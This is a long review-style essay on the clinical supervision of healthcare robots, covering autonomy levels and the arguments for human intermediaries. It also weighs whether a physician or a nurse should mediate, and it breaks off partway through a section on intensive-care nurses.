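# Clinical supervision of healthcare robots: whether a physician must mediate, and who decides when a robot is unsuitable for a patient

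## What do healthcare robots do, and what does supervising one involve?

A healthcare robot is a machine that senses, processes information and acts, physically or socially, on or around a patient. Its ability to act distinguishes it from a diagnostic program or a bedside monitor. *Robotics in Healthcare* (Silvera-Tawil, 2024) describes a constant cycle of sensing, computing and moving, and does not count devices without mechanical action as robots. In one of the first documented uses, in the 1980s, a robot helped to define the path of a brain biopsy. The International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, reports in *Service robots see global growth boom* (2025) that about 16,700 medical robots were sold in 2024, 91% more than the year before. Sales grew fastest for diagnostic and laboratory robots, a category that includes machines that have no contact with patients.

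A robot that has contact with patients usually has a human supervisor, often a clinician. A clinician is any licensed health professional, including nurses and physiotherapists as well as physicians, who are medical doctors. The clinician's role can range from steering every movement of a surgical instrument to reading last week's exercise log.

### What a robot can do to a patient

Surveys tend to sort healthcare robots by use. Silvera-Tawil, for example, divides them into service, assistive, socially assistive, teleoperated and interventional robots. For supervision, a more useful question is what the robot can do to the person in front of it.

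Socially assistive robots help through talk, gesture or company rather than physical force. Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults*, studied one of the best known, a 2.55 kg robotic baby seal that moves its flippers and makes sounds when people with dementia stroke it or talk to it. Others coach patients in physiotherapy, offering encouragement, feedback and reminders without needing to touch them, according to *Use of Socially Assistive Robots in Physiotherapy* (2025). These robots will seldom injure anyone. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of robots that work alongside clinical staff, lists the main risks of social and nursing robots as failed communication, inappropriate escalation, loss of privacy, bias and disrupted staff routines. In a typical case of harm, a patient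 would mention chest pain while chatting with the robot and no one else would find out.

Rehabilitation robots move, support or resist a patient's limbs or body during therapy. Some, called exoskeletons, are wearable frames. In *Exoskeletal-Assisted Walking in Veterans With Paralysis*, Spungen, Dematt and colleagues (2024) gave people with spinal cord injuries a powered exoskeleton, the ReWalk 6.0, to walk with at home. The most common harm is skin damage where the frame presses, which is usually mild. Ordinary leg braces, the older alternative, may be no gentler. *Randomized, crossover clinical trial on the safety, feasibility, and usability* (2025) recorded 17 adverse events over 100 sessions with the ABLE exoskeleton and 31 over 100 sessions with leg braces. More seriously, one veteran left the ReWalk trial with a stress fracture of the foot, probably an old one that recurred during walking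 in the device.

Lifting and repositioning robots support the patient's weight. Robear, a two-armed humanoid described in *Advancing healthcare through mobile collaboration* (2024), helps nurses transfer patients. Everyday devices are simpler. The "care robots" in *The effectiveness of care robots in alleviating physical burden and pain* (2024) included an electric mobile lift, which may do little sensing, and a bed that turns its occupant from side to side. The main danger is that the patient falls or strains a joint during a transfer. Transfers were already risky before robots were used. *Time Efficiency and Ergonomic Assessment of a Robotic Wheelchair Transfer System* (2024) notes that assisted transfers raise the risk of injury for both patient and caregiver, and this is a large part of the reason for building the robots.

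Surgical and other procedural robots often put an instrument inside the body, and the typical harm is injured tissue. With the da Vinci system, a surgeon sits at a console and robotic arms reproduce each gesture. The TSolution One, an orthopaedic robot, mills bone by itself while the surgeon watches. *Exploring robotic total hysterectomies* (2024) covers 295 operations to remove the womb using another system, the Senhance. The robot malfunctioned in 3.4% of them, mostly because of faults in the console, monitor or camera. The investigators judged that the system had probably caused one of the six adverse events, a bladder injury that forced the surgeons to switch to open surgery.

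Telepresence robots let a distant clinician see and speak to a patient, and delivery robots such as Moxi and TUG carry supplies around the hospital. Silvera-Tawil thinks most service robots pose little risk to patients because they hardly need to come near them. A robot can still collide with someone in a corridor. *Transformer-based human-motion forecasting coupled with safe reinforcement learning for telepresence robot co-navigation* (2026) reports 2,400 trials in a hospital-like corridor and a four-bed ward, counting every approach within 30 cm of a person as a near miss.

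These types overlap. Alter-Ego, the 1.2-metre robot in Digital Journal's *'Alter-Ego'* (2026), can stand in for a doctor working remotely, fetch a patient a bottle of water or guide the patient to treatment. A German project in idw's *Roboter-Kollege für die Station* (2026) is building a ward logistics robot that will also interact with patients. A hospital's approval of such a robot for deliveries does not cover its use as a companion, so the hospital needs to assess the robot together with its task.

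### Four jobs under one word

Supervision in the broad sense means that a clinician is responsible for the robot's use and can intervene, whether or not they are in the room. This role combines four jobs, and one person need not do them all.

Prescribing happens before the robot is used and involves a suitability decision, a judgment about whether a given robot may be used with a given patient for a given task. A contraindication is a feature of the patient that counts against use, such as fragile bones in a candidate for a walking exoskeleton. Mediating happens during the encounter, when a clinician introduces the robot, steers it or interprets it for the patient. Monitoring means watching the robot work, with the power to stop it. Reviewing happens afterwards, when someone reads the results and decides whether to continue, change the settings or withdraw the robot.

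In the ReWalk trial, different people did these jobs. Before randomisation, the investigators screened 424 veterans and excluded 210. Low bone density was the most frequent reason, and 32 candidates failed a basic skills test in the device. Trainers then worked with the exoskeleton group in hospital for up to 30 further sessions. At home, a companion stood by instead. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, requires a trained companion to accompany the user, but the companion need not be a clinician. The study team checked that the companion was physically able to help, and both user and companion had to pass an advanced skills test. Research coordinators made contact every week to review the logs.

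So professionals prescribed and reviewed the use of the exoskeleton, while a layperson could monitor it. Requiring a monitor can exclude patients, though. The lack of an available companion was among the reasons 15 veterans failed screening. Participants who took an exoskeleton home used it little, and Spungen and colleagues concluded that wider use would require safe changes to the device that reduce the demands on companions.

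Inoue and colleagues tested the PARO seal with almost no mediation by staff. In six Japanese group homes, staff put the robot on a table in the day room, announced that it was there, and left residents with it for an hour. They were to step in only if someone needed help to reach the robot or kept it from the others. There were no reports of harm among the 85 residents in the analysis. But staff had already excluded people who showed an aversion to the seal, and they confirmed each resident's condition and willingness on the day, so they still did the prescribing. The trial compared one such session a week with three. It had no arm in which a trained person guided the interaction, so we cannot tell from it whether guidance would have done more good.

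### In the loop, on the loop, and within limits

Engineers have names for the different degrees of monitoring, which a robot that leads arm exercises can illustrate. *Social robots in cognitive and speech rehabilitation for children with cerebral palsy* (2025) includes a hospital trial in Seville in which NAO, a small humanoid robot, played an imitation game with a child whose arm nerves had been damaged at birth. Suppose such a robot also has a camera, and its software tracks how high the patient lifts the arm and calls for a higher lift after ten good repetitions.

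With a human in the loop, the robot shows the therapist the proposed change and waits for approval before acting. With a human on the loop, the robot moves to the higher lift without waiting for approval, while the therapist watches and can stop it. Under supervised autonomy, the therapist sets the goals and limits at the start, such as lifting no higher than the shoulder this week, doing at most three sets, and stopping at any report of pain. The robot then chooses the exercises, their order and their pace within those limits.

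Supervised autonomy describes what a person sets before the robot acts, and being on the loop describes what the person does while it acts, so the two can go together. A therapist who sets the limits and stays to watch is doing both. If the therapist sets the limits and leaves to treat someone else, nobody is on the loop, however sensible the limits were.

Existing arm-training devices span this range. In *A Retrospective Clinical Analysis of Pain and Spasticity Outcomes* (2026), patients used the Armeo Spring, a frame that carries the weight of a weak arm. The physiotherapist defined the space in which the arm could work, selected the exercises and supervised every session. *Technology-Assisted Rehabilitation Gym for at-home Training (TARGeT) for stroke survivors* (2026), a study protocol, describes robots that adjust the difficulty to the user's performance so that people can train at home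 unsupervised. Unsupervised training depends heavily on the people who choose the device and review the results.

Wu and colleagues describe a still looser arrangement for systems that run several steps of care. People authorise the whole process as policy and then audit the exceptions, so the robot may have finished with a case before a human looks at it.

### The autonomy scale

A healthcare robot's role and supervision are usually summarized by a numbered level of autonomy, which grades how much of a task the robot does without a person. Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, noted that road vehicles had defined levels of automation but medical robots had none, and proposed six.

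| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | Tele-operated robot |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The person keeps continuous control; the robot guides or steadies | Surgical robot that constrains the surgeon's movements |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The person starts a task and monitors; the robot carries it out | Robot that sews where the surgeon has indicated |
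| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the person selects or approves one | Robot that plans a bone cut from scans and mills it after approval |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | "Robotic resident" operating under a senior surgeon |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot needs no person | Robot surgeon that performs an entire operation |

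*Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026) reports that no system has reached level 5, the last row, and most surgical robots on the US market are at the bottom of the scale. Dental implant robots show the difference between levels 1 and 2. In *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026), a level 1 robot steadies and constrains a drill that the surgeon holds, while a level 2 robot does the drilling itself, following a plan under continuous supervision.

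The scale is useful, but papers disagree about where it starts. Yang and colleagues and *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery* (2024) put tele-operated robots at level 0. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) reserves level 0 for operations with no robot and puts teleoperation at level 1. The da Vinci's level therefore depends on the paper, even though the machine and the surgeon's job are the same. Level 3 is also hard to apply. By definition, a person selects or approves the strategy, but one of the original examples is a powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts without the wearer's attention, so it is hard to see who approves the strategy.

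More importantly for supervision, a robot's autonomy level does not measure how dangerous it is. Yang and colleagues themselves warned that level 3 could mean very different things in a home-assistance robot and a surgical one. Lee and colleagues similarly note that the risk of an operation depends on the procedure. Wu and colleagues, whose simpler scale runs from low to high autonomy, place companion robots for long-term support at the high end and surgical robots usually near the bottom. A hospital that based supervision on autonomy level alone would therefore supervise these companion robots more closely than most surgical robots.

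### Four descriptions instead of one number

One remedy is to split autonomy into its parts. A technical report of the International Electrotechnical Commission, which sets standards for electrical equipment, asks of a medical system who generates the options, who selects among them, who executes the choice and who monitors the result. Nagy and Haidegger summarise it in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (2022), before presenting a six-level scale as a simplification. (Their scale calls level 3 "supervised autonomy", a narrower use of the phrase than the one above.)

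Wu and colleagues propose that developers and researchers report four things separately: what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the workflow can run without continuous human input; and who sets the goals, approves high-risk actions, can override the system and remains accountable.

A thyroid scanner in their review shows why this helps. Its developers aimed for "fully autonomous" ultrasound scanning. The robot does perform the scan, and the AI picks out features of any nodules, but safety staff supervise and clinicians interpret the findings. The term "fully autonomous" is therefore fair for the robot's movements but misleading if applied to the patient's care.

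A description of the arm-exercise robot's hardware is misleading in the opposite way, making the robot sound harmless because its body only demonstrates movements. But its software may tell someone with a recently repaired shoulder to lift higher, and the session may run to the end with no staff nearby. Perhaps the therapist can stop a session but has no say over whether the ward keeps using the robot with that patient. A single grade would not show this limit on the therapist's authority, which may matter more than anything about the motors.

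The proposal is limited because it comes from a narrative review and sets no thresholds. Wu and colleagues say that acceptable force, delay or rates of intervention differ too much between fields for fixed cut-offs. They also sort systems into four one-word levels, which brings back some of the imprecision. Still, the fourth description, of authority, covers something that the 0-to-5 scale leaves largely open. A person may have the authority to stop a robot that is already working, or the authority to keep it away from a patient in the first place. A hospital can easily give these to different people or forget to assign one of them. Any healthcare robot therefore raises the questions of who must be present and who may refuse its use.

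## Why have a trained person between the robot and the patient?

The ethical case for a human intermediary is most developed in mental health care, where a robot can do harm just by misinterpreting what someone says. Fiske, Henningsen and Buyx (2019), in *Your Robot Therapist Will See You Now*, examined therapeutic AI that interacts with patients through an on-screen face or a robot's body. One safeguard they considered was requiring a qualified mental health clinician to supervise every case. They called this an obvious suggestion but left open whether the requirement should be universal.

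Their reasons were practical. Many of these systems reach people outside established mental health services, where there may be no clinician to supervise, and machines were getting better at identifying psychiatric illness and at therapeutic conversation. Fiske and colleagues still recommended that embodied AI should "ideally" remain under the supervision of trained professionals.

At least five arguments support having a trained person between the robot and the patient, and they imply different duties for the clinician. Much of the literature concerns chatbots, which are not strictly robots because they have no body. Its conclusions about conversation apply to robots that talk but have little bearing on robots that lift people out of bed.

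### Judging what a patient means

The argument from context is that a trained person should interpret remarks that may signal a risk of suicide, because their seriousness depends on facts outside the remark that a robot perhaps cannot take into account, and a mistake could be fatal. If a patient tells a companion robot that it need not come next week, she may be going home on Friday, or she may be thinking of suicide. A clinician would consider her history, her mood that morning and whether anyone is expecting her at home. Fiske and colleagues make this argument about talk of self-harm. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of wellbeing robots, adds that a robot may fail to recognise suicidal thoughts at all, which would delay help.

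The premise about the robot is the most likely to become outdated. *Conversational AI should fill the white space in mental health care* (Kabrel, Stade and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised trial in which a generative AI chatbot improved symptoms of depression and anxiety. But lowering symptom scores is a different skill from picking out the one remark that matters. The paper also notes that comprehensive, tested protocols for handling acute risk do not exist yet.

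A more difficult objection is that a clinician's presence could stop the patient from making the remark the clinician is there to interpret. Coghlan, Leins and colleagues (2023), in *To chat or bot to chat*, report that people in embarrassing or stigmatising situations sometimes prefer a chatbot to a person, and may disclose more to it. Fiske and colleagues expect some patients to feel less ashamed of admitting to a machine that they have not followed their treatment. Kropf (2025), in *Mental Health, AI-based Care Robots and Fair Access to Healthcare*, suggests that some people would also find a robot's help with personal hygiene less embarrassing.

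It is hard to know how common this preference is. Fiske and colleagues cite a study in which patients leaving hospital overwhelmingly preferred a virtual agent to a person, but they did so because they could set the pace of the information, which has little to do with shame. In the interviews for *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, a majority of participants (eleven) found AI therapy agents unacceptable without any human involvement, and many wanted the software alongside sessions with a therapist. These findings are compatible, since someone may want to talk to a machine in private and still want a clinician to know how things are going. A preference for machines is therefore a good reason to keep the clinician out of the room, but not a good reason to remove the clinician altogether.

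### When someone else has to know

A therapist whose patient threatens to harm himself or someone else has an ethical responsibility to inform other services, third parties or the authorities. If a robot takes the therapist's place, nobody with that responsibility hears the threat, and the patient and any potential victim lose a protection. A person who can act on such threats must therefore oversee the robot.

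Fiske and colleagues found it "entirely unclear" how to put such a duty into practice for AI. Coghlan and colleagues discuss a user who reveals child abuse or domestic violence to a chatbot. A human practitioner may be legally required to report this, but it is less clear whether the chatbot's company is. A mistaken report could also cause an injustice and make people distrust the chatbot. One option they describe is software that scans what users write and passes emergencies to an experienced human moderator, who decides whether to report.

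In many places, though, nobody is available to receive the alert, and this is the hardest objection to mandatory supervision. Fiske and colleagues imagine a therapy bot that detects a raised risk of self-harm from the speech of someone in an area with no suitable services. A rule requiring a clinician would take away the bot without providing a clinician.

Rich countries have the same problem in a milder form. Kabrel and colleagues say that no human is available at many stages of mental health care. They put the wait for therapy at an average of around seven weeks in the United States and at four to five months in Germany, and cite evidence that patients tend to get worse while they wait. Coghlan and colleagues accept that a chatbot with some risk of harm may be justified when waiting lists leave a client with no other option.

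Supervision also takes staff time. Social Europe's *Robots in social care*, a critical commentary, argues that robots in Japan have moved workers from caring for people to supervising machines, often at far greater expense. If that is right, a strict supervision rule could reduce care even where clinicians are available.

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which discusses AI diagnostic agents in Sub-Saharan Africa, rejects the idea that human override is a luxury for well-resourced health systems. It demands that patients and clinicians be able to have a professional review the machine's output before anyone acts on it. Participants in *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* also considered human review essential, partly because models trained on data from richer countries may fit local patients badly. This is a good argument against treating review as a luxury,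 because the places with the fewest clinicians may have the machines that most need checking. However, a right to review does little for patients who must wait two months for a reviewer.

Whether a trained person is needed has to depend on what the patient would otherwise get. A robot that offers company and reminders may be better than nothing even without a clinician, but one that could injure the patient, or whose advice might replace a trip to hospital, may be worse. Fiske and colleagues warn that health systems could use AI as an excuse to cut human services, which would create the shortage that seems to justify the robot. As a compromise, they propose that systems offered outside mental health care should have to demonstrate reliable routes to risk assessment and referral. Applied strictly, this requirement would rule out the bot in their own example, unless a distant crisis line counts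 as an appropriate service.

### Consent from someone who may not know what a robot is

Patients need some understanding of what a robot is before they can consent to it. Fiske and colleagues point out that an elderly person or someone with an intellectual disability may not understand what a robot installed at home is, or that it monitors them. Conversely, a patient may wrongly assume that a doctor is reading the messages they send to a chatbot. Bioethics Today's *Heartstrings and Hardware*, which discusses LOVOT companion robots in elder care, warns that people with dementia may have moments of confusion about the robot's status. Consent based on such a mistake is not valid, and the robot is poorly equipped to detect the mistake, so someone trained to check the patient's understanding has to do it.

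That argument covers only patients whose understanding is in doubt. For other patients, requiring a go-between can itself override their wishes. Kropf argues that if a care robot could improve people's mental health without endangering it, and they consent, withholding it would be hard to justify. This depends heavily on the robot helping without doing harm, and Kropf concedes that most studies are short and don't show how people will react once the novelty has worn off.

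The point about choice still holds, and some patients and families share it. *Conditional acceptance of emotion-recognition-enabled smart care devices for home-based rehabilitation* is a survey of prospective users and family caregivers. Respondents most wanted a device to react to pain or discomfort, preferably by asking the user what to do. Family caregivers most often wanted final control to stay with the user, who in home rehabilitation is the patient.

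Supervision also makes the conversation less private, since the clinician is one more listener. *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry* partly answers this objection by noting that a therapist can introduce a trainee or supervisor who sits in on a session, and the patient can decide how far to trust that person, whereas an AI system that records and analyses the session goes unnoticed. The privacy objection is therefore strongest against monitoring that the patient does not know about. But an introduction does not help much if the patient has no right to send the observer away. Patients should at least know who can see what, and should have some unmonitored conversations when the risk is low enough.

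### Attachment and obedience

Patients in therapy often transfer feelings from other relationships onto the therapist, who has learned to notice this and work with it. Fiske and colleagues observe that with a robot, "there is no person on the other side of this transference". *Care ethics and the transformation of care* describes the same imbalance, in which the robot simulates responsiveness but can't be affected by anything that happens to the patient. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (2023), an ethical framework for care robots, adds that attachment could affect the patient's freedom, since an attached patient might refuse to part with a robot regardless of its benefit to their health or its threat to their privacy.

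People may also obey robots too readily. Fiske and colleagues cite research in which people complied more with a robot's request than with a person's. That could help someone change a stubborn habit, but it could also lead a lonely patient, with no one to talk it over with, into something they have not thought through. The argument for a trained outsider is that they can tell when affection or obedience has gone too far, which a robot cannot judge and the patient may be the last to notice.

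Kropf doubts that any of this counts against robots in particular. Human carers also create dependence by being kind and attentive, and this rarely worries anyone. A machine has no intention to deceive, so the charge of deception concerns the people who build or present it. Kropf also thinks robots fill gaps in care more than they displace human company. Some care professionals are also open to robots. Soljacic, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues interviewed 32 people, mostly physicians, social workers and chaplains, for *Robots in healthcare as envisioned by care professionals* (2022). The participants did not reserve any part of care for humans, not even spiritual care, but they wanted humans to remain the main carers.

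These replies show that attachment is a poor reason to ban robots, but they are weaker arguments against supervision. Kropf expects staff to identify the robot as a machine and to anticipate dependence before they use it, which is a form of supervision. *Critical Insights about Robots for Mental Wellbeing* (2025) warns that without professional oversight, robots could lead to dependency or reduce access to human care. It recommends limiting interaction time and setting realistic expectations of what the robot can do.

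A clinician's presence could even make patients more likely to comply with a robot when they shouldn't. During consultations for *Bringing a socially assistive robot to the paediatric emergency department*, some feedback suggested that families' trust in hospital staff extended almost automatically to the robot. Patients may defer to a robot because a nurse introduced it, so the nurse protects them only if she is also prepared to contradict the robot.

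### Who answers for the harm?

A caregiver quoted in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) imagined a robot delivering the wrong drugs to the wrong room and asked, "Who takes the blame?" Andtfolk and Estman argue in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare* (2026) that the robot cannot. They draw on Katie Eriksson's theory of caring as an ethical response to another person's suffering. On this view, responsibility requires being able to respond to the person who suffers and to answer for one's actions, and a robot that executes programmed functions can do neither. Since someone must answer for harm in care, the responsibility stays with humans. Andtfolk and Estman name caregivers, designers and institutions, so their conclusion is much broader than requiring a clinician at the bedside.

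Clinicians who expect to be blamed for a decision want the power to change it. Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues (2026) held focus groups with 38 intensive-care nurses in Istanbul for *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement*. The nurses saw authority and accountability as inseparable, and found AI recommendations useful only if they could question, delay or override them. They opposed letting robots give medication autonomously or enter patients' spaces unsupervised. But they were responding to scenarios, and most had rarely used AI at work, so the findings reflect their professional principles more than their experience of robots. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* similarly argues that it makes no sense to hold a clinician accountable for a recommendation she could not decline, though it discusses AI in general.

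Naming a responsible clinician is therefore not enough. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, which says effective oversight requires a supervisor with knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and a practical ability to intervene. A nurse in charge of a whole ward of robots at night might know the machines well and have the authority to stop them, but have no time to look at what they are doing, so she would be there mainly to take the blame. *Humanwashing* (2026) similarly criticises developers who offer a "human in the loop" as reassurance but pay too little attention to what that human's oversight means.

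Some critics reject the clinician's role more directly. Price (2026), in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, argues that giving physicians final responsibility suits modern medical technology badly, and that providers are poorly prepared for the burden. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes an article in the medical journal JAMA that goes further, arguing that keeping humans in the loop may worsen diagnosis and treatment. Its authors include a venture capitalist and a health technology executive. Whether supervisors catch mistakes is an empirical question. Even if they caught none, somebody would still have to answer for the mistakes, but that could be a hospital or manufacturer.

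### Bringing a human back at defined moments

Robots also differ too much in risk for one rule to suit them all. A robotic seal in a day room needs less supervision than a machine that mills bone. *Balancing Innovation and Control* recommends oversight in proportion to the potential harm to patients, and says that human review of every AI output is not always practical or necessary. *The augmented clinician as a framework for human-AI collaboration in mental healthcare* uses stricter language, calling the human in the loop "a non-negotiable default", but what it requires is that the clinician keep authority over all clinical decisions, and a robot that plays a patient's favourite song makes no such decisions.

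Ars and Lambert, a physician and a professor at the University of Namur, take a middle position in an essay on the ethics of medical robots. They think it would be foolish, and sometimes dangerous, to forgo what robots do better than people. But they worry that fascination with a robot's performance leads users to hand over too much, and that doctors lose the hands-on experience they would need if the robot failed. They therefore propose protocols that define the specific situations in which a human must re-enter the decision, with ultimate responsibility always remaining with a human.

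The essay does not list those situations, so the proposal's value depends on how well others specify them. *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) offers one attempt. With the user's consent, the software would reply by itself when stress is low, a moderator would review the exchange when stress is moderate, and a professional would intervene directly when it is high. One practitioner could then oversee several conversations. The roles are clear, but how the software would tell low stress from high is much less so. That takes the same judgement of context that created the need for a clinician. The software might rate a patient who sounded calm about ending her life as low-stress and reply without involving a human.

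Exercise is easier for a robot to supervise. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that guides patients with diabetes through a rehabilitation programme. If a patient does fewer repetitions than expected, the robot encourages them to finish. If it has already done so, it asks on its screen how they are and whether they would like a longer rest or some water. The robot also has instructions for dealing with physical problems and can alert staff to anomalies in the patient's health data. Software can count repetitions and compare a reading with a limit, but it will have difficulty detecting pain that a patient is hiding.

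Another option is to restrict the robot to certain tasks, so that nobody relies on it to detect the critical moment. The framework in *Virtual Reality–Enabled Physical AI Training for Supportive Nursing Robotics* includes a "role-boundary map", which bars the robot from work that needs clinical judgement and leaves it only tasks in which errors are manageable and reversible. This approach is rigid, since staff would have to redraw the map whenever the robot or the patients changed.

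Ars and Lambert's proposal can therefore be quite precise when the trigger is a measurement, a task or a date. For a robot that leads exercises after a shoulder repair, the therapist might return before the first lift above shoulder height, whenever the patient reports pain or asks for a person, and once a week regardless. The weekly visit matters because it does not depend on anyone noticing a problem. Precision is much harder when the trigger is the meaning of what someone says. Designers can have the software pass every doubtful remark to a human, but each false alarm takes up staff time, which brings back the problem of access.

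### Being there and being responsible

Kabrel and colleagues use "in the loop" loosely, to mean something close to supervision in the broad sense. A clinician or care coordinator need not watch each conversation, but AI makes no clinically important decision alone. They also exempt some validated tools with fixed protocols, such as Rejoyn, a digital treatment for depression symptoms that a clinician prescribes and the patient then uses largely unmonitored.

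The argument from accountability supports only the need for a clinician who answers for the robot and has the power to refuse or stop it. She can do this from another building. The duty to warn requires someone who will receive an alert and can act on it quickly, but that person can be elsewhere too. A clinician can also interpret an ambiguous remark remotely, if she can see what led up to it and reach the patient in time.

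Consent is the clearest reason to have a trained person present. Explaining a robot to someone with dementia and seeing whether she has understood are hard to do from a distance, and staff may need to repeat the process as her understanding changes. Staff also need contact with the patient to notice whether she is becoming attached to the robot, though not necessarily during sessions. Attachment can develop over weeks, so a clinician who regularly sees the patient without the robot may learn more about it than one who sits through every session.

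None of these arguments justifies always having a trained person present with a robot that only talks. If the robot bears a patient's weight, however, it makes sense to have someone close by, because a supervisor in another building cannot catch a patient who falls. That person needs to know how to stop the machine and support the patient, which does not obviously require a physician.

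## Does that person have to be a physician, and at every encounter?

Doctors' organisations want the person in charge to be a doctor, and they say so most firmly in the World Medical Association's *WMA Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025). The association, an international federation of national medical associations, narrows "human in the loop" to "physician-in-the-loop". It says a licensed physician, "rather than any user", must review all AI outputs and keep final authority over them before they affect a patient's care. Where several professions share that care, the physician should consult the others but keeps ultimate clinical responsibility.

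The association also lets AI perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently, as long as humans remain accountable, but it gives no examples. This allowance is hard to reconcile with the main principle, since AI hardly works independently if a doctor checks every output before it takes effect. For administrative and educational AI, the association asks only for responsible use and appropriate human oversight.

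The association's position does not mention robots, whose outputs include movements as well as advice. The arm-exercise robot, for example, calls for a higher lift after ten good repetitions. If each call is an output, a physician would have to approve every one, perhaps several times in a session. If the output is the exercise plan, a physician could approve the plan and its limits once, and the robot could then work within them while a therapist watches the patient. The second reading is more plausible because it leaves some room for the independent tasks that the association allows. On either reading, the physician can be elsewhere, because the association wants physicians to review what AI does and answer for it but does not require them to attend each encounter.

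Delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) voted in June 2026 to seek laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous AI to fit into a physician-led team and work "at the direction of the treating physician", according to Henry (2026) in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. This standard is easier to apply to robots than a review of outputs, because a direction can cover six weeks of exercise, while a reviewer has to keep pace with the machine. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* reports that the policy began with a proposal from Texas, where doctors oppose AI as an independent tool for diagnosis or prescription and as a substitute for a physician in managing care. Utah already has a pilot of autonomous prescribing, so the question is a practical one.

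The best reason for insisting on a physician is diagnosis. A patient who tires early in a robot-led session may be bored or may have heart failure, and a physician's training covers more of the possible explanations than a therapist's does. Having one responsible physician also gives the patient one person to turn to. But the physician does not need to watch the hours of exercise in which no symptom appears. The World Medical Association also asks for liability to be shared in proportion to each party's role, including developers and healthcare organisations, rather than fall entirely on physicians.

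### The nurse as go-between

Nursing researchers in Japan give the central place to nurses. Kyoko Osaka of Kochi University developed the Model for the Intermediary Role of Nurses in Transactive Relationships with Healthcare Robots, in which a nurse connects the patient and the robot. Tanioka, Locsin and colleagues (2021), in *Intentional Observational Clinical Research Design*, set out its five assumptions:

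1. Humanoid robots need an intermediary if people are to use them safely and effectively.
2. Robots serve in rehabilitation, recreation and the care of older adults.
3. The ethical and moral standards of nursing guide good care that involves robots.
4. Technologies of health and nursing are elements of caring.
5. Nursing is both a discipline and a profession.

Only the first of the model's five assumptions concerns the need for a go-between, and the model includes no argument for it. None of the five gives a reason for the go-between to be a nurse rather than, say, a physiotherapist.

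Osaka (2023), in *Development of a Robot Therapy Program with Interaction between Older Adults*, gives the intermediary four tasks: understanding what the robot can and cannot do, using it in activities, recommending the use of robots in health and social care, and identifying problems of ethics, security and safety. It is odd to give the last two to the same person, because someone whose job includes recommending robots may be slow to report that one is upsetting a patient.

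Researchers use the model together with a broader theory by Tetsuya Tanioka, a nursing professor at Tokushima University. In *The Development of the Transactive Relationship Theory of Nursing (TRETON)* (2017), Tanioka treats nursing as a relationship that can include intelligent machines as well as people, and calls it "transactive" because every exchange within it is a transaction. Tanioka also assumes that nurses use technologies of care, that machines with AI can mimic human interaction, that people's relationships with such machines depend on technology, and that nursing ethics should guide them. Tanioka based the theory on a literature review and the standard concepts of nursing theory (person, nursing, environment and health), not on a trial.

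Tanioka's practical argument is easier to assess. A licence guarantees that a nurse is competent to assess patients and make decisions, and robots had no similar standard. If nurses stay out of decisions about how to use robots, engineers or "business giants" will make them. This is a good reason to give a say to nurses, and also to therapists and physicians, who hold licences and know the patients too.

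The evidence behind Osaka's model is thin. Osaka's first test involved four people with dementia and a doll that nodded, spoke and sang, with a remote-controlled speaker fixed to its chest for conversation. The participants showed interest and surprise, and sometimes fear. Staff explained the doll, encouraged the participants to respond, repeated what it had said and dealt with unexpected faults. Later sessions used observation and heart rhythm measurements to compare robot therapy with visits from a dog. Osaka found that the two benefited motivation and activity about equally, and concluded that even a cheap robot could help with an intermediary's support.

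A comparison between a robot and a dog cannot show what the intermediary contributed. That would require comparing sessions using the same robot with and without an intermediary, and Osaka reports no such comparison. To show that the intermediary should be a nurse, researchers would also have to try other staff in the role.

Tanioka and colleagues offer more direct observations of older adults talking with Pepper, a humanoid robot. Conversation was difficult without an intermediary because people struggled with the robot's speed and tone of speech, and its software did not wait for slow answers. The researchers call the intermediary "indispensable", but they describe someone making up for the faults of one robot. A robot that spoke clearly and waited for answers would need less of this help, although a frightened patient might still want a familiar person nearby. *The experience of older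 persons with mental health conditions* (Tanioka, Betriana and colleagues, 2021) adds qualitative case studies, which can show how nurses help but not how much difference they make.

The group's work also suggests that other staff can mediate. In *Characteristics of transactive relationship phenomena*, a 2018 observation of older people doing gymnastics led by Pepper, the intermediaries were care workers. Osaka notes that nurses, care workers and physiotherapists all use such robots and need the skills of an intermediary. Their employers may not be teaching these skills. *Issues in applications of nursing care robots* cites a survey of 311 Japanese care facilities in which 63.1% lacked sufficient manuals, though the survey covered aids as simple as sliding boards. A care worker who has practised with the robot is probably a better intermediary than a nurse or physician who has not.

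### Where intensive-care nurses draw the line

The Istanbul nurses who tied authority to accountability also specified what a robot may do. Sengul and colleagues asked each of seven online focus groups to discuss five scenarios, including robotic care of a patient, a question of authority within the team, and a persuasive but wrong AI recommendation.

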